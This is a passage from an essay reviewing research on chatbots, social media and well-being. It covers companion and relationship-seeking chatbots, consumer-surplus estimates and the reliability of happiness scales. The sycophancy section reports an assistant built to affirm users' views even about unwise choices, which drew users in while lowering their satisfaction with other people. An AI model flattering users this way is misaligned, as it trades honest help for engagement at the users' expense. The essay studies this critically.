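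Sadness at losing something, such as a good friend who lived nearby, can also be a sign that it was worth having. Kirk and colleagues reply that people usually feel better understood as a friendship deepens, whereas their participants felt less understood as the month went on. That reply is fair, and it fits the lack of any gain in well-being. But even in the last session, participants found the friendly models more engaging than the reserved ones. Wanting and liking were diverging in this trial, and nobody knows how large the gap would have become in a year.

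The effects on engagement and attachment were strongest at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5, while the highest dose put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28. So people may become more engaged with and attached to a moderately friendly chatbot, like those they already use, than to an effusive one.

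### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots can also appeal to people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created three assistants by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o different instructions. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views and reasoning, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned what the user said.

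In the main study, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with one of these assistants over three weeks or had no assistant. The conversations were about personal matters, and the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is most likely to cause harm in these cases, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

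People who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations, and more understood, than people who talked to the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with others as before, so their opinion of that time had apparently changed. The researchers suggest that the assistant had raised their standard for interactions with people. The neutral group felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but in the sycophantic group that gap had almost closed.

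However, the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated. The assistants did not differ in their effects on people's general mood over the three weeks.

The same study found that the sycophantic assistant made people more inclined to take their problems to it and slightly less satisfied with other people. Participants still preferred advice from friends and family on average, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one.

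Another 500 people exchanged a few messages with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which. Asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

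The 500 people chose an assistant after a few minutes, before any effect on their friendships could have appeared, and the researchers did not follow them afterwards. Their choices therefore don't establish that people choose what is bad for them, and a user who picks the assistant that makes her feel understood may be getting what she wanted. But a company can't rely on such choices to find out which assistant serves people best over several weeks. If it offers all three and lets users decide, more than half may end up with the flattering one.

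People's willingness to follow advice is also weak evidence that the advice helps them. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but their well-being does not improve. A choice-based standard would normally count people following the advice in its favour, since they could have ignored it.

### Company for the lonely

Several trials have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) compared a conversation with an AI companion to other ways of passing the time. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much it would help them, whereas Facebook users overestimated how much 20 minutes on the site would cheer them up. People who expect too little from a companion app may refuse to try it even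 if it would help them, so judging the app by their choices would make it look worse than it is.

De Freitas described a longer study in an article published in the Greek newspaper To Vima. About 1,100 people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale every day for a week, and those who talked daily to an AI companion the researchers had built reported an average drop of 16 points. A review of this research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes the relief as temporary and attributes it to users' sense of being heard.

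How long a drop in loneliness lasts matters a great deal to anyone who judges experience by adding up moments. A 16-point drop that lasted one of a person's 16 waking hours would lower her average loneliness for the day by one point. That is still an improvement, provided the conversation does not replace something that would have helped for longer.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which first-year university students texted daily with a supportive chatbot, texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, or kept a journal. The chatbot improved their mood more than journaling did, but two weeks later, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. The trial may overstate the benefit of texting another student, because the review notes that those students had briefly met in person beforehand.

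In this trial, students' choices matched their well-being reports. Students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue afterwards, and those who had texted the chatbot were less likely to. If the chatbot had made students want to use it without liking it, we would expect them to have been keener to continue.

Some smaller or more specialized studies are also favourable. The review cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion app designed for wellness reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomized trial in which 120 severely lonely students benefited from following a detailed plan of conversations with Replika, a companion app. These results are weak evidence about chatbots built to maximize use, since an app that follows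 a support plan has a different aim. They are some evidence that a chatbot can offer emotional support without making lonely people worse off.

The largest trial, by contrast, found that personal conversations with AI reduced well-being. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a *Fortune* report by Osmonbekov (2026), puts the number of participants at 12,365 and adds that people found the conversations pleasant, even though their well-being fell.

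The trial doesn't show that the chatbots' design was to blame. Talking about their worries every day for a month might lower people's spirits whoever is listening, and the control group had no comparable task, such as keeping a diary. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) named this kind of rumination as one way the conversations might backfire. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, personal conversations had slightly worse results than political ones, which is consistent with this explanation. The French researchers also asked their participants to talk to AI, and people who seek out such conversations themselves may react differently.

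The evidence on longer-term effects is so far only observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed more involved with their chatbots reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may turn to Character.AI because she is already lonely. The people who answered both surveys may also differ from the 63 percent who answered only the first.

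### What users would need to be paid

Economists have begun to value chatbots with the method they used for social media. In a 2025 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Collis and Brynjolfsson reported that users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. According to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), they multiplied this by 82 million American users and 12 months to get a consumer surplus of about $97 billion a year.

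Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, describe the method and bring the figures up to March 2026. They asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum that the survey picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated how many users would keep access at any price, then calculated the mean and median WTA:

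| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion by July 2026. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from a growing number of users.

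The mean is far above the median. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about the price of a sandwich and a coffee, while 12 percent turned down $500. Facebook's value is spread more evenly among its users. The median user wanted about $100 in both the 2018 experiment and Sunstein's survey, although the mean there and in later studies was broadly comparable to the mean for AI.

These offers were hypothetical, unlike those in the 2018 Facebook experiment, and people may be quick to agree to a sacrifice they will never have to make. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that their estimates leave out any harm from "digital addiction".

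People may want a lot of money to give up AI because it helps them at work, rather than because they crave it. Almost half of the users in the survey used AI at work, and those users valued it more. A programmer who would need to be paid $500 to go a month without AI may be thinking of her deadlines, which a survey about loneliness or mood won't capture. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI did not detectably change how many hours people worked, but hours worked do not measure how much people got done.

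Embarrassment may also make some prices too low. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) found that people reported less interest in AI when its purpose was companionship, and that they thought others were more interested than they said they were themselves. The paper interprets this as a sign of stigma. When it corrects for stigma, its estimate of the consumer surplus from a free romantic companion becomes positive. It calls this the mirror image of the social media trap, because people may turn down an AI companion they would privately value.

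### Does the Facebook pattern recur?

People who left Facebook felt better but still wanted money to stay away. The chatbot trials reproduce parts of this pattern.

| Trial | Comparison | What changed | What did not detectably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI assistants, compared with one day | Less loneliness, more support and more contact in person | Emotional state, broader well-being, working time |
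| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking model, compared with a reserved one | More attachment and more interest in AI companions, with a shrinking lead in engagingness | Emotional health, social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic assistant, compared with a neutral one | More inclination to seek its advice, less satisfaction with other people | General mood, time spent with others |
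| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations with AI, compared with usual habits | More loneliness, more depressive feelings and more dinners alone, with lower life satisfaction | Effects were adverse in every category of outcome |

People's social lives changed more readily than their general mood, which is a reason not to judge chatbots by happiness and life satisfaction alone. If Zhao and colleagues had asked only about emotional state and overall well-being, they would have concluded that two weeks without AI made no difference. Loneliness is a feeling that people report, so it fits within the well-being standard, but someone has to decide how much a fall in loneliness counts when mood stays the same.

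The two trials that changed a chatbot's manner are the most relevant to engagement-driven influence. In both, people were drawn to the more ingratiating version, but their general well-being did not improve. This is a milder finding than the one for Facebook. A chatbot that increases people's attachment without improving their well-being may be wasting their time, but these trials do not show that it makes them unhappy. Life satisfaction was lower in the French trial, but that trial tested daily personal conversations with AI, not a feature designed to hold attention.

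The amount people would have to be paid to give up AI also conflicts with their well-being less sharply than it did for Facebook. The typical user would give up AI for about $11 a month, so there is little conflict to explain. Any serious conflict is probably among the minority who would refuse hundreds of dollars. But Zhao and colleagues' trial excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week, so we don't know how the people who value AI most would feel without it.

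These studies also do not compare the price a person would charge to give up AI with that same person's well-being. The survey of prices did not ask its participants to go without AI, and the deactivation trial did not report what each participant would have charged. The French researchers planned to measure well-being and also ask participants how many euros they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a week. Their plan noted that this price might increase even if well-being did not. The price does not appear in the abstract of their results. If the daily conversations raised the price while making people lonelier and less satisfied, that would be the closest parallel yet to the Facebook result.

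## Are well-being reports more reliable than choices?

If the French trial both raises the price of giving up AI and lowers well-being, someone will have to decide which result to believe. A fair way to compare the two kinds of evidence is to apply the same tests to both. A measure should give the same result when nothing relevant has changed (stability), register real changes in people's lives (sensitivity), and not lean in one direction (bias). Adding up many people's answers also requires that the same answer mean the same thing whoever gives it (comparability).

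### Stability

Answers to well-being questions depend partly on the questions around them. In every year but 1972, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asked people how happy their marriages were before asking about their general happiness. Bond and Lang (2018) note in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that this order may change how much people's marriages affect their answers about general happiness.

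People also interpret the same question differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Their interpretations often differed from what researchers assume and varied between social groups. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, many people included their family's happiness in their own, and unemployed people thought mostly about the present while people with jobs considered more of their lives. Small changes in wording brought people's interpretations closer to the one researchers wanted.

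A randomized trial avoids much of this trouble. In the 2018 Facebook trial, the people who left and the people who stayed answered the same questions about the same four weeks, so odd wording would shift both averages equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The wording would matter only if leaving Facebook changed how people reacted to it.

Randomization helps less with stated prices, because researchers usually want to know what a product is worth, and an oddity in the question distorts that figure directly. In April 2018, Sunstein used an online marketplace for small tasks to ask 439 Facebook users how much they valued the platform. Some stated the most they would pay per month to use it, and the others stated the least they would accept to stop. The median willingness to pay was $1, and 46 percent of that group would pay nothing. The median willingness to accept was $59.

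Sunstein's larger, nationally representative survey covered nine platforms, including YouTube, WhatsApp and LinkedIn. Among users, the median WTP was between $5 and $10 for every platform, and the median WTA was between $88 and $100. Estimates of consumer surplus use means, which differ less. Facebook users' mean WTP was $17.58 and their mean WTA was $95.54. For 172 million American users, Facebook's surplus is about $3 billion a month based on WTP and $16 billion based on WTA.

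Economists often attribute the smaller gap for goods such as mugs to loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Sunstein knows of no other product with a gap as large as the one for social media, so he also attributes that gap to people protesting against being charged, and to people naming a WTA without thinking of what else the money could buy. For example, someone who asks for $99 may not have considered what she could do with $60.

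If those are the causes, the true value lies somewhere in the very wide range between WTP and WTA. But Sunstein also suggests that social media may be a "wasting time good", which people use from habit and consider worthless on reflection. For people who use it this way, a WTP of zero would be accurate, and their hours of use would overstate its value to them.

People who did not use Facebook also gave a median WTP of $5 a month. They were turning it down for free, so their answer is hard to take literally. Perhaps $5 is what people say when a survey asks them to price an app.

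Irrelevant numbers also affect the prices people name, as the $102 offer apparently did in 2018. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people named different prices depending on what researchers told them about the range of possible offers, though the range should make no difference to someone who knows what a thing is worth to her. To avoid this effect, Allcott and colleagues kept their own range secret.

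They also compared their prices with those from other studies. In one American panel, the median price for hypothetically giving up all social media for a year was $205 in 2016 and $322 in 2017. The higher figure is about $27 a month, yet the median user in the 2018 experiment wanted $100 to give up Facebook alone for four weeks. A long break may be easier to plan around, and the two samples differed, but it is hard to believe that people value all social media at about a quarter as much per month as Facebook alone.

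### Sensitivity

The prices people set for leaving a platform reflect real differences between them, since heavier users ask for more. Prices are much less informative about differences between platforms. The median user asked for exactly $100 a month for each of Pinterest, Snapchat and WhatsApp, probably because people tend to pick round numbers. The ranking of platforms also varies between surveys. X came well below Facebook in Aral and colleagues' survey, but in Sunstein's, the mean was higher for X ($104) than for Facebook ($96).

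Reports of well-being have a different weakness, which is that the effects of a single app are small compared with everything else that makes people more or less happy. To see how many people a trial needs, suppose that it has n people in each of two groups and that scores have an SD of 1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual test, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a trial to have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that really exists, the true effect d has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. So

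d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

A trial must be four times as big to detect an effect half as large. Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD, roughly that of psychological therapy, requires 174 people in each group. Detecting the gain from leaving Facebook requires about 1,940 per group for the 2018 effect of 0.09 SD and about 4,360 for the 2020 effect of 0.06 SD.

Researchers can reduce the number of people a trial needs by measuring well-being before it starts. Much of the variation in final scores comes from differences in how happy people already were, and adjusting for their first scores removes that part. If the first and last scores have a correlation of r, the trial needs (1 − r²) times as many people.

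| True effect | No adjustment | Adjustment with r = 0.5 | Adjustment with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 per group | 131 | 89 |
| 0.09 SD | 1,940 per group | 1,450 | 990 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 per group | 3,270 | 2,220 |

Even the 2018 experiment was fairly small. Its 580 leavers and 1,081 stayers gave about the same precision as two groups of 755. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for first scores, but with a correlation of 0.7 between first and final scores, they would still have needed 990 people per group for 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.09 SD. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, because smaller ones don't pass the test. This may partly explain why the estimated effect was lower in 2020, when the sample was far larger.

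The problem is much worse in small trials. With 70 people in each group and no adjustment, the margin of error is about ±0.33 SD. Such a trial would miss a true effect of 0.09 SD more than nine times out of ten, and any significant benefit it did find would be at least 0.33 SD, nearly four times the true effect. Allcott and colleagues say they would probably have detected nothing with the sample sizes of earlier experiments.

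A null result from a trial of that size therefore provides almost no evidence about whether social media affects well-being, and ten such results aren't strong evidence that it has no effect. How informative a null result is depends on its margin of error. Zhao and colleagues' trial of two weeks without AI assistants could easily have missed an improvement in mood as large as the one from leaving Facebook, whereas Kirk and colleagues' estimate for relationship-seeking chatbots was precise enough to rule out a change of that size.

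### Bias

People who quit Facebook for a study know that they have quit, and some may report feeling better because they think the researchers want to hear it. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Drug trials can guard against it by giving half the patients a placebo so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but there is no placebo for quitting Facebook.

To check for demand effects, in which participants shade their answers to suit the researchers, Allcott and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study whether they thought the researchers had an agenda. Among both those who left Facebook and those who stayed, 62 percent saw no particular agenda or weren't sure. The other 38 percent might have shaded their answers. This could have created a false difference between the groups if they had disagreed about what the researchers wanted, but their guesses were very similar. Participants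 could also have worked out which group they were in and answered accordingly. The effects should then have been different among those who thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad for people, but they were not detectably different, and the estimates showed no pattern suggesting bias.

This check is good but not conclusive. Comparing effects between subgroups takes more people than detecting an overall effect, so the study could have missed a modest bias. The question also can't identify people who sincerely expected to feel better and so rated their month more favorably, without thinking about the researchers. Before the experiment, two-thirds of participants agreed at least somewhat that people who used Facebook less would soon find they didn't miss it. However, participants were evenly divided on whether Facebook makes people more or less happy, so not all of them expected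 to feel better.

What people did afterwards is also evidence that their answers weren't just polite. Those who had left social media were more likely than those who had stayed to click on an emailed link to tools for limiting its use, and more of their accounts stayed inactive. Trials that change a chatbot's manner can reduce the risk of polite answers further, because everyone gets a chatbot and nobody needs to know what the other version was like.

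People who left Facebook reported clear gains when they looked back over four weeks but not in their daily text messages, and this discrepancy is harder to dismiss. The messages showed no significant effect in any single week, and the estimates were, if anything, largest in the first. A person who has a theory about Facebook can apply it more easily to "the past four weeks" than to how she feels right now. On the other hand, each person answered each of the three text questions only eight or nine times in the month, and none asked about life satisfaction, which improved the most. If momentary feeling is what matters, 0.09 SD may still be a little high.

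The participants were also unusual. Facebook showed the recruitment advertisement to 1.9 million people. About 32,000 clicked on it, 7,455 agreed to take part, and 1,661 ended up in the comparison of leavers and stayers. The researchers found no systematic difference in results between the kinds of people who were especially likely to join and those who were especially unlikely to, but this check covered only characteristics they had recorded, such as age and income.

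Selection weakens the well-being reports more than the prices in one respect. Everyone named a price for leaving Facebook, but the study could measure how leaving felt only for people who would do it for less than $102. If some people depend on Facebook so much that they would refuse any ordinary sum to give it up, the well-being results leave them out, even though the prices include them.

The prices people state may not be sincere either, because many surveys ask about offers that nobody will carry out. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the answers. Sunstein's hypothetical questions produced medians of $59 and $99 for giving up Facebook, while the median was $100 in the 2018 experiment, where people could be paid and checked. Researchers may also be unable to enforce the consequences they promise. In a 2018 study described by Allcott and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni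 told respondents that one in every 200 would have to live by their choice. They picked ten people, and only one gave them permission to enforce it.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Averaging well-being scores assumes that each step on the scale is the same size. Suppose everyone in group A rates their happiness as 5, while half of group B answer 3 and half answer 6. Group B's average is 4.5, so A seems happier. But we know only that a 6 is better than a 5, not by how much. If people who answer 6 are really at a level of 10, and the other scores match people's real levels, B's true average is 6.5, which is higher than A's 5.

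Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem is general. Rankings can be reversed whenever one group's happiness is more spread out than the other's, because stretching the top of the scale favours the group with more people at the top, and stretching the bottom hurts the group with more people there. Even if happiness in both groups follows a bell curve, their ranking cannot be reversed only if the spreads are exactly equal, which practically never happens.

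A second difficulty is that an answer category such as "pretty happy" is broad. As Bond told Purdue University (2019), people within it may differ in ways that such studies can't measure.

Bond and Lang reversed nine well-known findings by respacing the scale. One was that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer between 1973 and 2006. If happiness follows a bell curve, average happiness fell slightly as income rose. But the spread of happiness narrowed over the period, so the average rose with income if the distribution has a long enough tail of very unhappy people. Another finding came from Moving to Opportunity, a programme that offered poor families help to move to better neighbourhoods. The programme chose families by lottery, so random assignment does not by itself protect a result from this objection.

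One reply is to compare medians instead of means, because stretching the scale cannot change who is in the middle. If slightly more than half of group B answered 3, B's median would be 3 and A's would be 5, and A would stay ahead however large the step from 5 to 6 was. But a median can miss changes among people far from it, so a feed could make a tenth of its users miserable without changing the median.

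Another reply uses the time people take to answer. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, confirmed in an online experiment that people answer more quickly when their feelings are further from the border between two categories. Someone who instantly picks "very happy" is probably well past the border, and someone who hesitates is probably close to it. Response times therefore give information about differences within a category. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, extended the method to other things researchers can't observe directly, including willingness to pay, which it may also help measure.

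Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that satisfaction scores predict what people later do. In long-running surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia, people who gave lower scores to their homes, jobs, relationships or health were more likely to move house, quit, separate or go to hospital the next year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and family size, though often by a small margin. In most cases, the chance of leaving rose by a fairly similar amount with each step down the scale.

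These results make it very unlikely that the scores are arbitrary. But they can't settle a dispute between reports and choices, because Kaiser and Oswald checked the reports against choices. Reports and choices agree about jobs, since people who are unhappy in a job tend to leave it. But it is in doubt whether people who are unhappy with a feed leave it too.

The most direct reply is to find out how people space the answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The researchers summarized each person's spacing as

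C = SD of the gaps between answers ÷ the largest SD those gaps could have

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, and around 36 percent of the people who passed the researchers' checks said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave similar results. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height, and the spacing of their ratings implied a C of about 0.14.

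On a scale from 0 to 6, if the last step is five times as large as each of the others, C is 0.4, and few people space their answers that unevenly. But group B pulls ahead as soon as the last step is more than twice as large as the others, when C is only 0.14. The objection therefore succeeds against this comparison even with ordinary spacing, because the two groups' answers are spread so differently.

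Published results are less sensitive to the spacing of the scale than the example is. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60 percent could change sign under some respacing of the scale, but only about 25 percent under a spacing as uneven as people typically use. Hardly any of the main results that were statistically significant to begin with changed sign under typical spacing. They also give a simple test for a result that no respacing can reverse: at every cut-off on the scale, the same group must be more likely to score above it. The example fails this test because A has more people who answer at least 4, while B has more who answer 6. Deactivation trials could report this comparison at no extra cost.

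Marginal statistical significance and the relative sizes of effects are less robust. Results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lose significance under typical spacing, and the 2020 Instagram result, with a p-value of 0.016 before correction, is in that range. The amount of income that would make up for losing a job varied a great deal with small changes in spacing. The same must be true of the $2,600 that four weeks without Facebook seemed to be worth, since that figure also comes from dividing one effect on well-being by another.

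### Do different people use the scale alike?

Even if everyone's steps are equal, one person's 70 out of 100 may be another person's 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured such differences by asking 3,358 Americans to rate things that should be the same for everybody, such as the darkness of a circle. They found that they could describe each person's habits quite well with two numbers:

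reported score = shifter + stretcher × score on a common scale

Someone with a high shifter gives high ratings to everything. Someone with a high stretcher uses more of the scale, so the same change in her life moves her answer further.

These habits differ between groups as well as between individuals. Other things equal, married people rated the researchers' test items about two points higher than unmarried people, so some of the extra happiness they report may come from how they use the scale. Correcting for scale use barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the links between anxiety and those characteristics. Differences in scale use and random errors in people's answers together accounted for more than half of the apparent variation in well-being between people.

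The habits also change over time. When the same people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90 percent of the variation in stretchers persisted, but only about 55 percent of the variation in shifters did. Following the same people therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

Random assignment solves most of this problem, because both groups should contain the same mix of habits in using the scale. Benjamin and colleagues give two exceptions. One is an influence that changes how people use the scale, which would be a form of response shift. The other can arise even when nobody's habits change. Suppose an app raises one user's well-being by a point and lowers another's by a point, so that the true average effect is zero. If the first user has a stretcher of 1.2 and the second has a stretcher of 0.8, their reports will change by +1.2 and −0.8, and the trial will show an average gain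 of 0.2, because people with larger stretchers count for more.

Some respondents use only a few prominent numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that people with less education are especially likely to do this, and that it has led researchers to consistently underestimate the effect of income on life satisfaction. This is another reason to doubt that the average Facebook leaver gained close to $2,600, since underestimating the effect of income inflates that figure.

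Prices are distorted too, because a dollar is worth more to someone who has few of them. Suppose two people would miss Facebook equally, but one earns $20,000 a year and wants $40 to give it up, while the other earns $200,000 and wants $400. Consumer surplus calculations count the richer person's loss ten times as heavily. This distortion is easier to correct, because researchers can ask people what they earn but can't look up a person's stretcher.

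### Which evidence for which question?

Well-being reports are stronger evidence than choices of whether a product or design makes people feel better or worse on average, when the reports come from a large randomized trial. In such a trial, the context of the questions, differences in how people use the scale, and most of the uncertainty about the spacing between its points affect the treatment and control groups alike. Prices that habit may have inflated cannot show whether the product makes people feel better or worse.

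Choices are better evidence of what people will do, such as how many would leave for $50. They can also capture purposes that a survey left out. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of medical students who ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train, a decision they had prepared for carefully. Their rankings matched their expected happiness and life satisfaction only 70 to 80 percent of the time. Some put prestige first, or where their spouse wanted to live. When people know their options this well and no system has been shaping their habits, a choice that doesn't maximize happiness is poor evidence of a mistake.

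Neither well-being reports nor choices are good measures of an app's dollar value, so someone who needs a figure should report a range from each method. Comparing raw well-being scores between countries, generations or kinds of user is also risky, because the groups may use the scale differently.

So the first claim for the well-being standard holds only in a narrower form. When a system has shaped people's choices, their well-being reports are a more reliable guide than those choices to whether the system makes people feel better or worse on average, provided that it hasn't distorted the reports too.

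The feed user wants to know how the feed affects her, and an average is of limited use for that. She remembers feeling better in the months without the feed, but she knew she had given it up, and she may have picked months that were going to be good anyway. She could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to use the feed, then rate her mood each evening. If the feed's effect were 0.09 SD of her day-to-day variation in mood, and each day were independent of the last, she would need about 1,940 days with the feed and as many without it to detect the effect, which is more than ten years in total. An effect of 0.3 SD would take just under a year to detect.

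## Is a well-being standard less paternalistic?

Suppose the feed user tosses her coin every morning for a year, finds that her mood is clearly better on days without the feed, and still keeps scrolling. A researcher who concludes that the feed makes her worse off doesn't stop her from doing anything, but he does contradict her about her own life, and she might call that paternalistic. Whether she is right depends on what she means by "paternalistic".

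### Ends, means and restrictions

A user who calls the researcher paternalistic might mean that he has imposed his own view of what is good for her. He thinks her mood is what matters, while she cares more about keeping up with her sister. This is paternalism about ends. She might instead mean that he has overruled her judgement about how to get what she wants. If she scrolls to cheer herself up and he tells her it doesn't work, they disagree only about the means. Or she might fear that someone will use his findings to take the feed away, which would restrict what she may do.

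In a 2016 paper on how to judge welfare when people's choices are inconsistent, Bernheim separates ends from means with the example of Norma, who picks a yellow box over a red one because she thinks it contains bananas. The yellow box actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples, which she prefers to pears. An analyst who gives her the red box overrides her choice of box, but she gets the fruit she would have picked if she had looked inside. If the analyst instead decides that pears are better for her than apples, he overrides her preference between the fruits themselves. Bernheim argues that no economic research supports doing this, because experiments have shown that people misjudge what their options will give them, but not that they want the wrong things.

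A measure of welfare can be paternalistic about ends or means even if nobody restricts anything. An economist who publishes a finding that using Facebook makes its users worse off contradicts many of them but doesn't stop them from using it. Restricting them takes a further decision by someone with power over the platform. The claim that the well-being standard is less paternalistic is therefore best understood as being about ends and means.

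### Taking the person's word for it

An analyst who corrects people's choices has to decide which choices were mistakes. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, doubt that analysts can do this without relying on their own idea of what is good for people. They imagine a couple who are determined to use protection during sex but, in the heat of the moment, don't. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard the later choice given evidence that the couple's brains had malfunctioned. But nobody knows how to recognize such a malfunction, and Loewenstein and Ubel suspect that we side with the earlier intention simply because we think the couple will be better off in the long run.

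An analyst who measures people's experience directly, as Kahneman and Sugden proposed, does not need to diagnose anyone. Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argued for the same approach to illness in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*. They thought people's preferences were unlikely to reveal much about what it is like to live in different states of health.

Loewenstein and Ubel's argument has some force as a complaint about paternalism. When they were writing, British officials decided whether to pay for new drugs partly by asking members of the public how much time or money they would give up to be rid of various conditions. Many of those people had never had the condition they were asked about. Someone with diabetes may find it more patronizing for healthy strangers to guess what her life is like than for a researcher to ask her.

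Chetty (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and Public Policy*, holds that economists who accept that people make mistakes can still identify good policies "in a non-paternalistic manner". One method he considers is to measure people's happiness from their own reports, so that the policymaker's tastes don't affect the measure. For example, Stutzer and Frey found that people with long commutes are less satisfied with their lives, although in standard theory cheaper housing or better pay should make up for the commute. An economist can report this without claiming that any particular commuter made a mistake.

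But the commuter has only told the economist how satisfied he is, not that satisfaction is what he wants most. The economist adds that premise himself if he concludes that the commuter would be better off living nearer to work. An analyst who discards a choice as a mistake must identify something the person misunderstood, and the person can reply that she understood it. The economist doesn't have to identify any misunderstanding, so the commuter has no chance to make that reply.

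### What people would choose over being happier

Assuming that people always aim at their own happiness would be harmless if it were true. But an analyst cannot tell whether it is true by observing what people choose and how they feel afterwards. Someone who takes a job and is miserable in it may have misjudged it, or may have expected to be miserable and wanted it for another reason.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, got around this by comparing people's choices with their own predictions. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 Cornell students. The surveys drew on 13 scenarios with two options each. One scenario described a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep, and another job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours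 and allowed six hours of sleep. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Anyone whose answers differed was knowingly choosing the option they expected to make them less happy.

Choices and predictions agreed 83 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they usually did so in one direction, as these examples show:

| Expected to be happier with | But would choose | Share who answered this way | Share with the opposite conflict |
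|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep (national sample) | Higher pay | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep (students) | Higher pay | 23% | 1% |
| A sociable college (students) | A more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Work that interests them (students) | A more practical career | 35% | 3% |
| An apple (students) | An orange | 3% | 2% |

The student figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. The researchers included the choice between the apple and the orange as a check, since they could think of little reason to pick a fruit except to enjoy it. Very few people gave conflicting answers about the fruit. If carelessness had caused the other conflicts, they should have been about equally common in both directions.

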